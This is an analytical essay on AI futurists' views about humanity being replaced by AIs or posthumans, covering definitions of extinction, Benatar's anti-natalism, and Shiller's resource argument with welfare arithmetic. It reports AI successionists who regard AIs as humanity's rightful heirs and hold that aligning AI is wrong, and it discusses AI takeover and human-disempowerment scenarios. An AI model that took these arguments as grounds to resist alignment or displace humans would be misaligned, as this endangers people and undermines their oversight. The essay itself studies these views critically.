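# Should Humanity Be Replaced? Pro-Extinction and Extinction-Neutral Views Among AI Futurists

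## What "human extinction" can mean

Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence think it would be good if artificial or radically altered beings replaced *Homo sapiens*. Others think the end of the species would not matter much as long as such beings existed. Critics describe these views as support for human extinction, or something close to it, but many of those criticised reply that preventing human extinction is among their highest priorities. The disagreement is partly real and partly due to "human extinction" having more than one meaning.

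Two people can both say "we should avoid human extinction" and mean different things. One means that *Homo sapiens* should go on existing. The other means that the world should always contain worthy descendants of ours, whether those are people like us, genetically redesigned people or minds running on computers. If our species died out and left behind a thriving civilisation of machines, the first person would have lost what they wanted to protect, while the second might think everything went well. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025) uses a pair like this in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* to show how superficial the agreement can be, since one of the two might be working to bring about the outcome the other finds repugnant. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) goes further and calls the statement "I oppose human extinction"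 meaningless until the speaker explains it. That seems too strong, since both people would want to deflect an asteroid, but it is right about cases where successors could replace us.

### Who counts as human

In the narrow sense, humanity is the species *Homo sapiens*. Writers on AI risk often use this sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), for example, uses "human extinction" to mean the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. Biologists apply the same test to other animals, so the dodo went extinct when the last dodo died. In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns grants that this test makes it simple to tell when humanity has gone extinct.

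In the broad sense, humanity also includes any of our descendants or creations whose moral status is comparable to ours. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have all published similar definitions. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. For example, kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while smashing a statue may wrong its owner but not the statue. A machine that walked and talked might therefore not count as part of humanity, because it might lack comparable moral status.

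Several kinds of being might count as humanity's successors. A "posthuman" is a being that descends from humans, or that humans make, and that differs from them radically. Genetic engineering might produce posthumans within a generation or two, perhaps with bodies that don't age and computers wired into their brains. Another route is uploading, which means copying the structure of a brain into software that would run as a mind. On Bostrom's definition, which Finneron-Burns quotes, a successful upload keeps the original's memories, skills, values and consciousness, though whether it would be the same person is disputed. An AI built from scratch needs no human original. The AI most discussed in these debates is a superintelligence, which would be far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Torres compares the possible gap to the one between people and dogs, which can't learn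 what a stock market is however much they are trained.

Finally, a successor is any posthuman or AI that would take the place humans now hold. Torres points out that this vocabulary is awkward, because anyone who adopts the broad sense has to say that posthumans are human.

There is no single biological definition of "human" either. Finneron-Burns notes that scientists apply the word to the whole genus *Homo*, which once included *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis*. Whether "human" means the genus or only *Homo sapiens* makes no difference today, because no other species of the genus survives, but it would matter if a new one appeared.

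Finneron-Burns's own definition fits neither the narrow nor the broad sense. Finneron-Burns takes humanity to consist of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. This is stricter than the species test, because humanity could end while *Homo sapiens* lived on. Finneron-Burns argues that this would happen if a catastrophe left only one man and one woman who could survive but not rebuild the population, if a virus removed everyone's ability to reason, or if every human life became wretched. Under this definition, replacement by uploads or AIs would also end humanity, however well the machines did.

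### Terminal and final extinction

Under Torres's minimal definition, human extinction has occurred if there were instances of "humanity" at some time and there are none at some later time. The definition leaves open what counts as "humanity", so a world of machines without people meets it if the word means *Homo sapiens*, but may not if the word is used in the broad sense.

One could try to settle what "human" means, but it is easier to keep the species fixed and give different names to the different ways it could end. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, counts at least six types of extinction. Two of them matter here:

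- **Terminal extinction:** *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, with or without successors.
- **Final extinction:** *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever and leaves no successors.

Final extinction is terminal extinction with one more condition, so every final extinction is also terminal, as Torres notes in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*. This report is mostly about views on extinction that is terminal but not final, where the species is gone and something else has taken over.

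Torres uses "successor" to mean anything that succeeds or comes after us. Taken literally, that would make final extinction almost impossible, since rats and beetles would come after us too. The definition only works if a successor has to take our place more fully, for example by running a civilisation or at least by being the most capable agent around.

Final extinction and extinction in the broad sense are similar, but they differ when our successors are unworthy. Torres discusses the stock example of an AI that kills everyone and then does nothing except make paperclips. Because the AI has succeeded us, this is not final extinction. But if the AI has no moral status comparable to ours, humanity in the broad sense has still gone extinct. Torres uses the term "normative extinction" for cases where our successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

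Some older texts use these terms differently. In the comments under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post announcing a survey of philosophers, Torres used "terminal extinction" for a case in which the population falls to zero permanently and we leave no successors. Torres now calls this "final extinction."

### Going extinct and being extinct

Going extinct is the process of dying out, while being extinct is the lasting state of no longer existing. Torres compares them to dying and being dead. A person can dread a painful death without minding the thought of not existing, or mind both.

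The distinction matters because people who agree that extinction would be bad may object to different parts of it. Torres asks us to imagine a pandemic that kills everyone. One person might call it bad only because of the suffering and the roughly eight billion early deaths, which are harms of going extinct. Another might agree but add that being extinct prevents a vast number of future people from ever living. Both will think the pandemic is bad, but they will react quite differently to a painless, voluntary extinction.

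Behind this disagreement there are often two different ways of comparing outcomes.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing summed over everyone in it. The value of an outcome is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where each *w* is the wellbeing in one individual's life (a negative number if the life is bad enough) and *n* counts everyone who ever lives, including people far in the future. The size of *n* can swamp everything else. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that if the species lasts another 10 million years, with a fixed population and an average lifetime of 100 years, 500 trillion more people could live on Earth. The arithmetic is short: 10 million years is 100,000 lifetimes laid end to end, and 100,000 times a population of about five billion is 500 trillion. If those lives would be good on average, then on the total view being extinct costs far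 more than going extinct does.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. Mantella (2026) holds such a view in *La dictadura del futuro*, saying that acts and events are good or bad only if they affect some person, and only to the extent that they do. A child who is never conceived can't be worse off, so the loss of Sagan's 500 trillion future people doesn't make extinction worse. The suffering of the last generation still counts because those people exist, and Mantella includes it among the reasons a person-affecting theorist could give for thinking extinction bad.

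Torres cites two utilitarians with opposing views of voluntary extinction. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century philosopher who judged outcomes by total happiness, said that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes." Jan Narveson, who accepted a person-affecting form of utilitarianism, saw nothing bad in people choosing not to have children, even if that ended the species.

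Neither the total view nor a person-affecting view is limited to *Homo sapiens*. If an upload or an AI can have a life that goes well or badly for it, its wellbeing counts toward the sum on the total view, and on a person-affecting view an outcome can be worse because it is worse for that being. Someone who wants the human species in particular to survive needs a further reason.

### Five cases

The table below applies the definitions to five scenarios. In the asteroid and childlessness scenarios, no AI or posthuman is left to succeed humanity.

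| Case | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Everyone freely has no children | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Everyone uploads, and no biological humans remain | Yes, if belonging to the species takes a living body | No, so long as the uploads take our place | Whether an upload is still a human |
| Descendants change slowly over 100,000 years until they are another species | Probably | No | When it happened, and whether gradual change is a way of disappearing |
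| AIs displace humans and carry on | Yes if the last humans die, no if some live on | No | Whether the AIs are "humanity" in the broad sense |

The asteroid and the childless world get the same answers because the definitions describe only the outcome. The two cases differ only in the process of going extinct. The asteroid kills billions of people who wanted to live, while in the childless world, Torres estimates, the species dies out over about 120 years as the last people grow old. Not everyone would have to choose childlessness. Torres points out that a population whose fertility stays below replacement will eventually vanish, and that one that falls below its minimum viable size (estimates range from 150 to 40,000 people) lacks the genetic diversity to persist.

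Uploading is harder to classify. The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ask whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of human minds kept running. They leave the question open because they suspect that the answer makes little difference to most present work on preventing extinction, though they allow that it could become important later. By the species test, the answer seems to be yes, since *Homo sapiens* is a kind of animal and a program is not. But people who think they would survive uploading may object to calling it "extinction" if they believe nobody died. They could say, oddly but without contradiction, that the species has ended and all its members are fine. Someone who considers an upload a human in a new medium would go further and say that the species has not ended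 either.

The slow case has a different problem, which is that there is no last human. Animals are commonly classed as one species if they can interbreed, and presumably each generation in the story could have had children with the one before it. We find two species only if we compare the populations at the start and end of the 100,000 years, and these can't be tested because they never live at the same time. In the Daily Nous exchange, Torres called the change of *Homo sapiens* into a new posthuman species "phyletic extinction," treating it as a special kind of extinction. Finneron-Burns agrees that *Homo sapiens* could go extinct by evolving into another species of *Homo*, but presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not say that humanity had gone extinct. Their view would fit the biology if "human" refers to the whole genus.

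The speed and method of change can affect whether it counts as extinction. In Torres's scenario, genetic engineering produces posthumans within a generation or two, and the unmodified people living alongside them later die out. This is clearly terminal extinction, with a last death on a particular date, even though the surviving posthumans might be just like the beings that 100,000 years of gradual change would have produced.

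In the fifth case, an AI kills everyone and keeps running. This is what most people have in mind when they hear that AI could cause human extinction, but Torres classes it as terminal extinction, not final extinction, because the AI is itself the successor. On some versions of the broad sense, it would not be human extinction at all. Torres suggests that a person who used those versions could still call it a horrible catastrophe, but one more like genocide than "omnicide," the killing of everyone.

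AIs might also displace humans without killing them, by taking over the economy and the government. Neither definition would then apply. Sienicki and Sienicki put this in a separate category, "permanent human disempowerment," in which humanity loses any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and has no realistic way to regain it. People could still be alive and materially well off.

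## The range of positions, from favouring replacement to indifference

Whether a scenario counts as extinction is a separate question from whether it would be bad. Torres sorts philosophers' answers to the second question into three families: equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views. This classification works best for scenarios in which nobody is left. Machine successors complicate it, because people who agree about an empty world can disagree completely about one full of machines.

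### Three views of an empty world

All three families share what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death. Nearly everyone accepts this, including most people who think the world would be better off without us. Someone can want the species to end and still consider killing eight billion people an atrocity.

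On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only insofar as the process of dying out is bad, so it raises no moral problem of its own. A pandemic that killed everyone would, on this view, be the worst possible catastrophe, but only because it would have the highest possible death toll. One version is Narveson's utilitarianism, which permits universal childlessness. Another version is about right and wrong instead of good and bad. It comes from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong, roughly, if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns, whom Torres quotes, concludes that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it did no involuntary damage to the interests of people alive now.

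Further-loss theorists think extinction is a loss in addition to any harm done in dying out. The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. In a population of eight billion, the first catastrophe kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless thought the difference between the two catastrophes was much larger than the difference between peace and the first, because the last 80 million deaths would also eliminate all the value the future would have held. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote in 2013 that billions of painful deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing" about extinction. They thought the worst thing would be the absence of future generations.

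Pro-extinctionists hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, but they need not think it would be good. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, for example, calls an empty world the best possible world but declines to call it good.

Torres draws the disagreement as a graph. The horizontal axis shows the percentage of people who die in a catastrophe that unfolds over a week, and the vertical axis shows how bad it is overall. If every death adds the same amount, the line rises steadily, and all three families, fringe groups aside, agree on its path until it reaches 100%. At that point, the line levels off for equivalence theorists, perhaps because nobody remains to be harmed, and drops for pro-extinctionists. For further-loss theorists it jumps, by an amount that depends on how much they think is lost. Torres suggests that a moderate loss might add a few inches to the printed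 figure, while Parfit's might add miles.

Equivalence theorists deny that there is any further loss once everybody is dead, so Torres's graph levels off at that point. Mantella summarises their view as holding that the death of 90% of humanity and the death of 100% would be equally tragic, but the remaining tenth is another 800 million people, and on the graph their deaths count as much as anyone's.

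Equivalence theorists can even accept that the harm of a catastrophe rises faster as the death toll approaches the whole population. Torres argues that a catastrophe known to be the last would cause suffering that ordinary disasters don't, since people could no longer comfort each other with the thought that it isn't the end of the world. Equivalence theorists can count all of that suffering because it is part of the process of dying out.

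The graph covers only catastrophes, so it hides how much the families differ. A painless, voluntary extinction has no climb, only the step at the end. Narveson and Sidgwick disagree about whether that step exists, and a pro-extinctionist thinks it goes down, to something less bad.

Further-loss theorists give different accounts of what extinction would take away. The differences matter little if the world is left empty, because all of these things would be lost, but they matter a great deal if we have successors. In *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, Fanciullo separates the welfare of future lives from additional values, such as the value of humanity in itself, and argues against views that rely on the latter. If only welfare is lost, artificial beings with good lives could make up for it. Torres lists other losses, such as leaving the sciences unfinished or removing the only known beings who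 act for moral reasons. Successors could finish the sciences and, if they were moral agents, make up for the second loss too. Many further-loss views therefore give a strong reason to avoid final extinction but a much weaker one to avoid replacement. Torres notes that some of these views should count as pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*. Torres also counts transhumanists, who want to use technology to change human nature radically, as further-loss theorists, because extinction would stop us from becoming posthuman.

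### Pro-extinctionists who want no successors

The older kind of pro-extinctionism does not call for a successor to humanity. Some of its supporters are pessimists who think life is inherently bad. Others think life merely happens to be very bad, and point to the hundreds of millions of people who are malnourished or in extreme poverty. Environmentalists such as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement want people to stop having children for the sake of the biosphere.

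The philosopher David Benatar gives the most careful defence of human extinction in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that having children is always wrong, and that it would be better if humanity died out because no new people were born. His argument rests on an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. For someone who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. If that person had never existed, the absence of their pain would be good, but the absence of their pleasure wouldn't be bad, because nobody would be missing out. Benatar concludes that never existing is better than existing with respect to pain, and no worse with respect to pleasure.

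One could reject the asymmetry because of its conclusion. Benatar replies that intuitions often turn out to be prejudice, and that the asymmetry best explains several judgments about procreation that most people share.

Benatar also distinguishes two ways for a species to end. In a killing-extinction, humans or natural forces kill its members until none remain. In a dying-extinction, the members reach the natural end of their lives and nobody replaces them. The two can overlap, as when hunters kill so many animals that the survivors can't breed fast enough. Only a killing-extinction cuts lives short. A person who kills without proper justification also does wrong, whereas nobody does wrong when someone dies of natural causes at the end of a full life, though we may regret the death.

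Benatar concedes that a dying-extinction would also harm the last generation, whose hopes for the future would be thwarted and who would grow old with no younger people to grow crops or run hospitals. But he argues that some generation must go through this whenever the species ends, and that delaying extinction also harms everyone born in the meantime. He concludes that earlier extinction is better, but allows that a limited number of births might be justified if they let the population shrink gradually.

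If life is such a harm, one might worry that it would be better to end it now. Benatar answers that death is itself bad for the person who dies, because it deprives them of the good things in life and annihilates them. In *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, Leak (2026) treats the question as unresolved. Even if Benatar's answer failed, killing people against their will wouldn't necessarily be permissible. According to Torres, many pro-extinctionists explicitly forbid any method that violates people's rights or autonomy.

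This general rejection of killing has exceptions. The Gaia Liberation Front, a radical environmental group, calls our species a "cancer" on the biosphere and urges a few people to exterminate everyone else. Philipp Mainländer, a nineteenth-century German pessimist, proposed a universal refusal to have children and also thought suicide acceptable, neither of which involves killing others. His contemporary Eduard von Hartmann named no method, but wanted science and civilisation to keep developing until somebody found a way to end all life in the universe.

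A machine takeover would not give traditional pro-extinctionists what they want. Those who want to end suffering would gain nothing from handing the world to new beings who can suffer. Those who want to protect the biosphere might see intelligent successors go on destroying it, as Torres points out in Truthdig. Traditional pro-extinctionists agree with the pro-extinctionists among AI futurists that *Homo sapiens* should disappear, but on very little else. The traditional group wants final extinction, while these futurists want terminal extinction and regard final extinction as a tragedy, perhaps the greatest one possible.

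### Four positions on successors

Suppose worthy successors are possible, leaving aside for now what would make them worthy. There are four main positions on what should happen to humanity.

- Replacement is better. The world would go better if successors existed and *Homo sapiens* did not. This is pro-extinctionism of the kind that wants successors.
- Replacement is neither better nor worse. Once worthy successors exist, it doesn't matter in itself whether *Homo sapiens* survives. This is extinction neutrality.
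- Both should exist. We should create posthumans, but *Homo sapiens* should live on beside them. This is the coexistence view.
- Humans should stay in place. We should not create beings that would take over the position we now hold.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, describes replacement as a two-step plan to create or become a posthuman species and then let it replace humanity. People who favour coexistence accept only the first step. Torres thinks coexistence wouldn't last, but that prediction doesn't describe what these people want.

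The coexistence view also covers very different arrangements. Humans and posthumans might share power, or humans might live comfortably with no say in anything important. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) describes a scenario document, *AI 2040*, in which people willingly hand all power to virtuous AIs that run a utopia for them. This would disempower humans rather than make them extinct, but someone who opposes replacing humans could object to it almost as strongly as to extinction.

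Torres cites a suggestion by the transhumanist Ben Goertzel that "legacy humans" might persist into a posthuman era. Someone neutral about extinction could be happy with this, and equally happy if no legacy humans were left, provided nobody had wronged them. Someone who says "I don't know whether it would matter if our species ended" is unsure rather than neutral, and hasn't yet taken any of the four positions.

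Neutrality is also easy to confuse with the equivalence view, since both involve indifference to some kind of extinction. An equivalence theorist is indifferent to the state of being extinct, whether or not anyone succeeds us. A neutral person, in the sense used here, is indifferent only if worthy successors exist, and may well think that an empty universe would be a disaster. The table compares the views and assumes that both neutral people and those who favour replacement hold further-loss views about an empty world, as AI futurists usually do.

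| View | Painless, voluntary extinction with no successors | The same, with worthy successors | AI kills everyone, then flourishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Not bad | Not bad | Very bad, because of the deaths |
| Extinction neutrality | A disaster | Neither better nor worse than humans surviving too | Very bad, because of the deaths |
| Replacement is better | A disaster | Better | The deaths are bad, but the lasting state is better |
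| Traditional pro-extinctionism | Better | Little or no improvement, if successors suffer or do damage as we do | The killing is wrong and may achieve nothing |

Critics and defenders most often misunderstand each other over the last column. Neither neutrality nor a preference for replacement commits anyone to approving of the killing. But someone who holds the total view has to weigh the deaths against everything the successors might enjoy, and might conclude that the outcome was better on balance. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed could consider the successors' world better and still say that nobody may bring it about by killing people.

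Torres's own position is surprising for such a strong opponent of replacement. Torres reports in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) having been an active member, from 2009 to 2019, of the movements these articles now attack. In the paper on superintelligence, Torres claims to be an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications", which are fairly large. Torres is not a pro-extinctionist but has some sympathy with the philosophical, empirical and environmental arguments for being one, and with further-loss views, including one that Torres calls "humanism".

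A pure equivalence theorist would not object to a replacement that was painless and voluntary. Yet in Truthdig Torres writes as someone who values our species and believes it should survive and flourish. Torres could oppose replacement because any realistic version would involve suffering and early death. That reason is enough for an equivalence theorist, but it depends on a forecast. Torres could also oppose replacement on humanist grounds, which would hold even if the forecast were wrong but do not come from the equivalence view. Torres probably relies on both reasons, so a reader who rejects the forecast would need a fuller account of the humanist one.

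### Will, would, ought, and "I wouldn't mind"

People also make several kinds of claim about replacement, sometimes in the same sentence, and none implies the others. They may mean that it *will* happen, that it *would* be good, that we *ought* to bring it about, or only that it wouldn't trouble them.

Forecasts of human extinction are the easiest position to separate from endorsements of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has put the probability that AI will annihilate us above 95%, but he has also called for shutting down the research that might lead to it, so his forecast is clearly not an endorsement. The distinction is harder to see when the forecaster sounds cheerful. According to Truthdig, Google co-founder Larry Page holds that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. "Natural" sounds like part of a forecast, but "desirable" is a value judgment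 that would need its own argument even if the forecast were certain.

Thinking that an outcome would be good is also different from thinking we ought to cause it. The clearest example is Benatar, who holds that a world without people would be better but that killing people to get there would be wrong. A duty to cause the outcome requires a further premise about which means are permissible, and perhaps another about the chance of success. Someone might think that excellent successors would be an improvement on us but that we'd be foolish to try to build them, because we would probably build bad ones. The philosopher Derek Shiller, by contrast, argues that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources.

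"It wouldn't trouble me" is the weakest of the four, because it only expresses a feeling. A person may be untroubled because they think successors would be just as good, because they expect to be dead by then, or because they don't believe it will happen. Someone else may be convinced that replacement would be for the best and still find it terribly sad. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* describes a group in Silicon Valley who "aren't bothered" by the possibility of extinction, some of whom hope to bring it about.

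A post by Elon Musk on 5 October 2026 shows how easily the claims are confused. Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, so the metaphor suggests that humanity's job is to get AI started. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI read it as a claim that we are building a successor species.

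Taken by itself, the post expresses approval of superintelligence spreading through space. Readers could naturally infer from the metaphor that humans would be finished afterwards, since a bootloader has nothing left to do once the system is running. But Musk doesn't claim in the post that humans should die out or that anyone should cause this. Marcus may be right about what Musk thinks, but his reading goes beyond the text.

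### Built from scratch, or made out of us

People who welcome replacement can disagree about who should replace us. AI successionists want autonomous AIs, built rather than descended from us, to inherit the world. In a Vox passage that Torres quotes, Sigal Samuel defines them as people who think AI is "our rightful heir". They believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so they think it wrong to hold AIs back or even to align them with human values.

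Others want the successors to be transformed humans. They imagine people using superintelligence to merge with machines, upload their minds and live on as posthumans. The investor Peter Thiel is attracted to radical transformation, though not necessarily to replacement. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts that when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated and then answered yes. He went on to say that people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. These views are consistent if one thinks the changed beings would still be us.

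This dispute about ancestry also affects what people want done now. A thoroughgoing AI successionist sees alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, as an attempt to shackle our heirs. But people who hope to be uploaded by a superintelligence need it to be aligned, because otherwise it may kill them before they can be transformed. So a person can work full time on preventing an AI takeover and also hope that biological humans will eventually give way to digital ones. Torres objects to the word "successionism" partly because it draws attention away from such people.

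An upload that edits its own mind for a thousand years is one intermediate case. It has a human origin but may end up with less in common with us than an AI designed to resemble us. Someone who prefers transformed humans ought to be able to say whether it is the origin or the resemblance that matters.

### Placing a speaker

Most public statements about successors are too short to classify reliably. The answers to five questions are usually enough to identify the speaker's position, if they can be found.

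1. When the speaker talks about humanity surviving, does "humanity" mean *Homo sapiens* or also its descendants and creations?
2. Would being extinct be bad if nobody suffered, nobody died early and there were no successors?
3. If worthy successors existed, would it be better, worse or neither for *Homo sapiens* to be gone?
4. Would the successors be AIs built from scratch or transformed humans?
5. Is the speaker predicting replacement, judging it good, recommending it, or reporting a lack of distress, and what means would the speaker rule out?

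A hypothetical engineer, Mara, tells an interviewer, "Human extinction would be the worst thing that could happen. But in a few hundred years the minds running civilisation won't be biological, and I'm fine with that. I hope they'll be us, uploaded. Nobody should be forced into it."

Mara almost certainly uses "humanity" in the broad sense. Otherwise, Mara would be fine with something quite likely to lead to what Mara considers the worst thing that could ever happen. Calling extinction the worst possible thing suggests a further-loss view, though Mara might have been thinking only of the deaths. Mara hopes the successors will be transformed humans, so this view isn't AI successionism. Mara makes a forecast, reports no distress about it, expresses this hope and rules out coercion, but doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to bring replacement about.

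The interview doesn't settle the third question, because Mara could be fine with digital minds running civilisation and still want biological humans to be around. The interviewer could ask how Mara would feel if, long after the uploads took over, the last few million biological humans freely decided to have no children. If Mara thought that would be a loss even though the uploads were thriving, Mara would hold the coexistence view. If it seemed to make no difference, Mara would be neutral. If Mara welcomed it because the uploads could put the land and energy to better use, Mara would favour replacement after all.

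## The argument that successors would make better use of resources

The most developed argument for replacement concerns the best use of limited resources. People use land, energy and raw materials to live lives that are good but far from ideal. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Shiller argues that artificial creatures could live much better on the same resources, and that we should let them take our place once we can make them.

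The argument is about which children to have, and it involves no killing. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or human generations could shrink until the last one dies of old age. In Benatar's terms, this would be a dying-extinction. Shiller rejects any plan that relies on suicide or is forced on people who don't want it.

### From finite resources to artificial children

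The argument has four premises:

1. The resources that keep people alive are finite.
2. Artificial creatures could use those resources to live much better lives than ours.
3. If we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at comparatively little cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Nothing about human existence outweighs the gain.

Therefore, once we can make such creatures, we should let humanity die out and give them the resources.

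The second premise assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, emotion and creativity. It also assumes that leaving out human failings will be comparatively easy, because a designer would have no reason to copy them. Evolution shaped us to survive rather than to be happy, so we age, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly.

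Shiller calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle and compares it with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's view that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Savulescu had medical choices in mind, such as avoiding a harmful trait. Shiller sees no moral reason to limit this view to biological children, since it shouldn't matter whether a child is made of silicon.

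The conclusion is milder than "engineer our extinction" suggests. Shiller argues that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do, but leaves open whether we have a duty to do it and allows that people may have a right to natural children. The last humans would also have to live in reasonable comfort, which Shiller thinks is possible because their artificial progeny would keep them company. But a footnote goes much further than the main thesis and suggests, as about equally plausible, that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth. This would end the suffering of wild animals and free up still more resources.

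In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres quotes Shiller's passage about resources and calls the view pro-extinctionism. The label is accurate, but Torres doesn't mention that Shiller rules out force.

### Flaws, repairs and variety

One objection is that human imperfections may make our lives better. Succeeding at something difficult may be worth more than getting whatever you want, and a flawless creature might find nothing difficult. Shiller accepts that obstacles can improve a life but doubts that we happen to have the ideal set of them. We don't teach our children to be bad with money in the hope that they will value financial stability more. If some flaws help, designers could build them into our successors, along with whatever lifespan turns out to be best.

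Another objection is that repairing humans might be simpler than replacing them. Shiller replies that our bodies aren't easy to fix, and that genes and environment interact in such complicated ways that starting from scratch would probably be easier. Even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. This is a good reply to proposals for genetic enhancement, but uploads wouldn't need farmland either. If uploading works, human minds could gain most of the efficiency that Shiller expects from artificial ones.

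The objection from diversity is that we protect gorillas and blue whales without asking whether something happier could use their habitat, so we should protect humans too. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than we do, that humans have been terrible for the variety of nature, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings just to add variety. But Shiller also concedes that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities. Since *Homo sapiens* would then survive, the argument is no longer a case for extinction. It becomes the still radical claim that humans should have a very small share of the world's resources.

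### One budget, two populations

Suppose the same resources could support either 10 billion humans with a welfare of 5 each or 1 trillion digital minds with a welfare of 6 each. These numbers are invented, but a hundredfold difference in population isn't far-fetched. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a case where the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. They also argue that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans, fitting thousands of years of experience into one year.

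Digital minds might enjoy life more, too. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that natural selection would have made our pains stronger than our pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever reproducing again, while no single meal affects its reproduction nearly as much. Engineers could give digital minds pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

Assume for now that people alive today do equally well whichever population comes next.

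| View | Humans | Digital minds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10 billion × 5 = 50 billion | 1 trillion × 6 = 6 trillion | Replacement is better, by 120 to 1 |
| Average view | 5 | 6 | Replacement is better |
| Person-affecting view | Worse for nobody | Worse for nobody | Neither is worse |

On the average view, only welfare per individual matters, so the larger population doesn't count in replacement's favour. Replacement is still better because the successors' average welfare is 6 and the humans' is 5. It is also better if we give extra weight to those who have less. If we add up the square root of each individual's welfare, so that each further unit counts for less, replacement is still about 110 times better.

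The person-affecting verdict changes if people alive now would hate to be among the last humans, because replacement would then be worse for them. The happiness of the digital minds couldn't make up for this, because nobody would have been worse off if those minds had never been made.

The total view can also allow for doubt about whether digital minds would be conscious. Let *p* be the probability that they would be, and assume that they have no welfare otherwise. Replacement has the higher expected total if

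p × 6 trillion > 50 billion

which is true whenever *p* is above 1/120, or about 0.8%. So someone who was 99% sure that the machines would feel nothing should still prefer replacement, if they simply maximise the expected total. The average view is much more cautious. If a world without conscious beings scores zero, *p* has to be above 5/6, or about 83%.

### How many digital lives there could be

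Shiller writes about one planet, but longtermists have estimated how many lives could be supported by all the resources our descendants could reach. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the number of possible future human lives at 10³⁵ or more, and at 10⁵⁸ or more if digital people count, as Newberry (2021) reports in *How many lives does the future hold?*. The larger figure is based on an estimate of computing power. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to one of the book's chapters, the matter and energy we might be able to use would allow at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, or about 10²⁷ for each of the 10⁵⁸ lives. In the passage reproduced in *How big is the cosmic endowment*, Bostrom imagines a civilisation that sends self-replicating probes to the stars at half the speed of light or faster.

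These figures describe how many lives the universe has room for. Newberry estimates that we should expect about 10³⁰ lives, or 10²⁸ for someone extremely pessimistic about settling space. The higher estimate is smaller than Bostrom's figure by a factor of 10²⁸, but still more than a billion billion times the number of people who have ever lived.

Figures this large reduce the consciousness threshold almost to zero. If a biological future would contain 10³⁵ lives and a digital one 10⁵⁸ equally good lives, the digital future has higher expected value on the total view as long as the chance that digital minds are conscious is above one in 10²³. It seems more reasonable to suspect a flaw in reasoning that lets a tiny probability of an enormous benefit decide everything than to accept this conclusion.

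### Keeping humans on a small share

A larger future also has more room for humans. Multiply the original budget by 1,000 and keep 10 billion humans on one of the thousand parts:

- **Full replacement:** 1,000 × 6 trillion = 6,000 trillion
- **Humans on one part:** 999 × 6 trillion + 50 billion = 5,994.05 trillion

Full replacement is still better on the total view, but only by about 0.1%. Anyone who thinks human continuity is worth slightly more than 0.1% of the total will prefer to keep the humans.

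That weight is small only in proportion. Keeping the humans still means 5.95 trillion fewer units of welfare, as it did with the original budget, and a strict believer in the total view will object just as much. For the humans' welfare alone to justify that loss, each unit of it would have to count about 120 times as much as a unit of the successors' welfare. The larger budget makes a difference if the value we put on human continuity grows with the stakes, or if we are dividing resources between moral views because we don't know which is right.

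Shulman and Bostrom recommend dividing resources between humans and digital minds. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds, and giving humans 0.01% and digital minds the rest. They estimate that, on the total view, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. By ordinary human standards, it may also be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds would make civilisation much richer.

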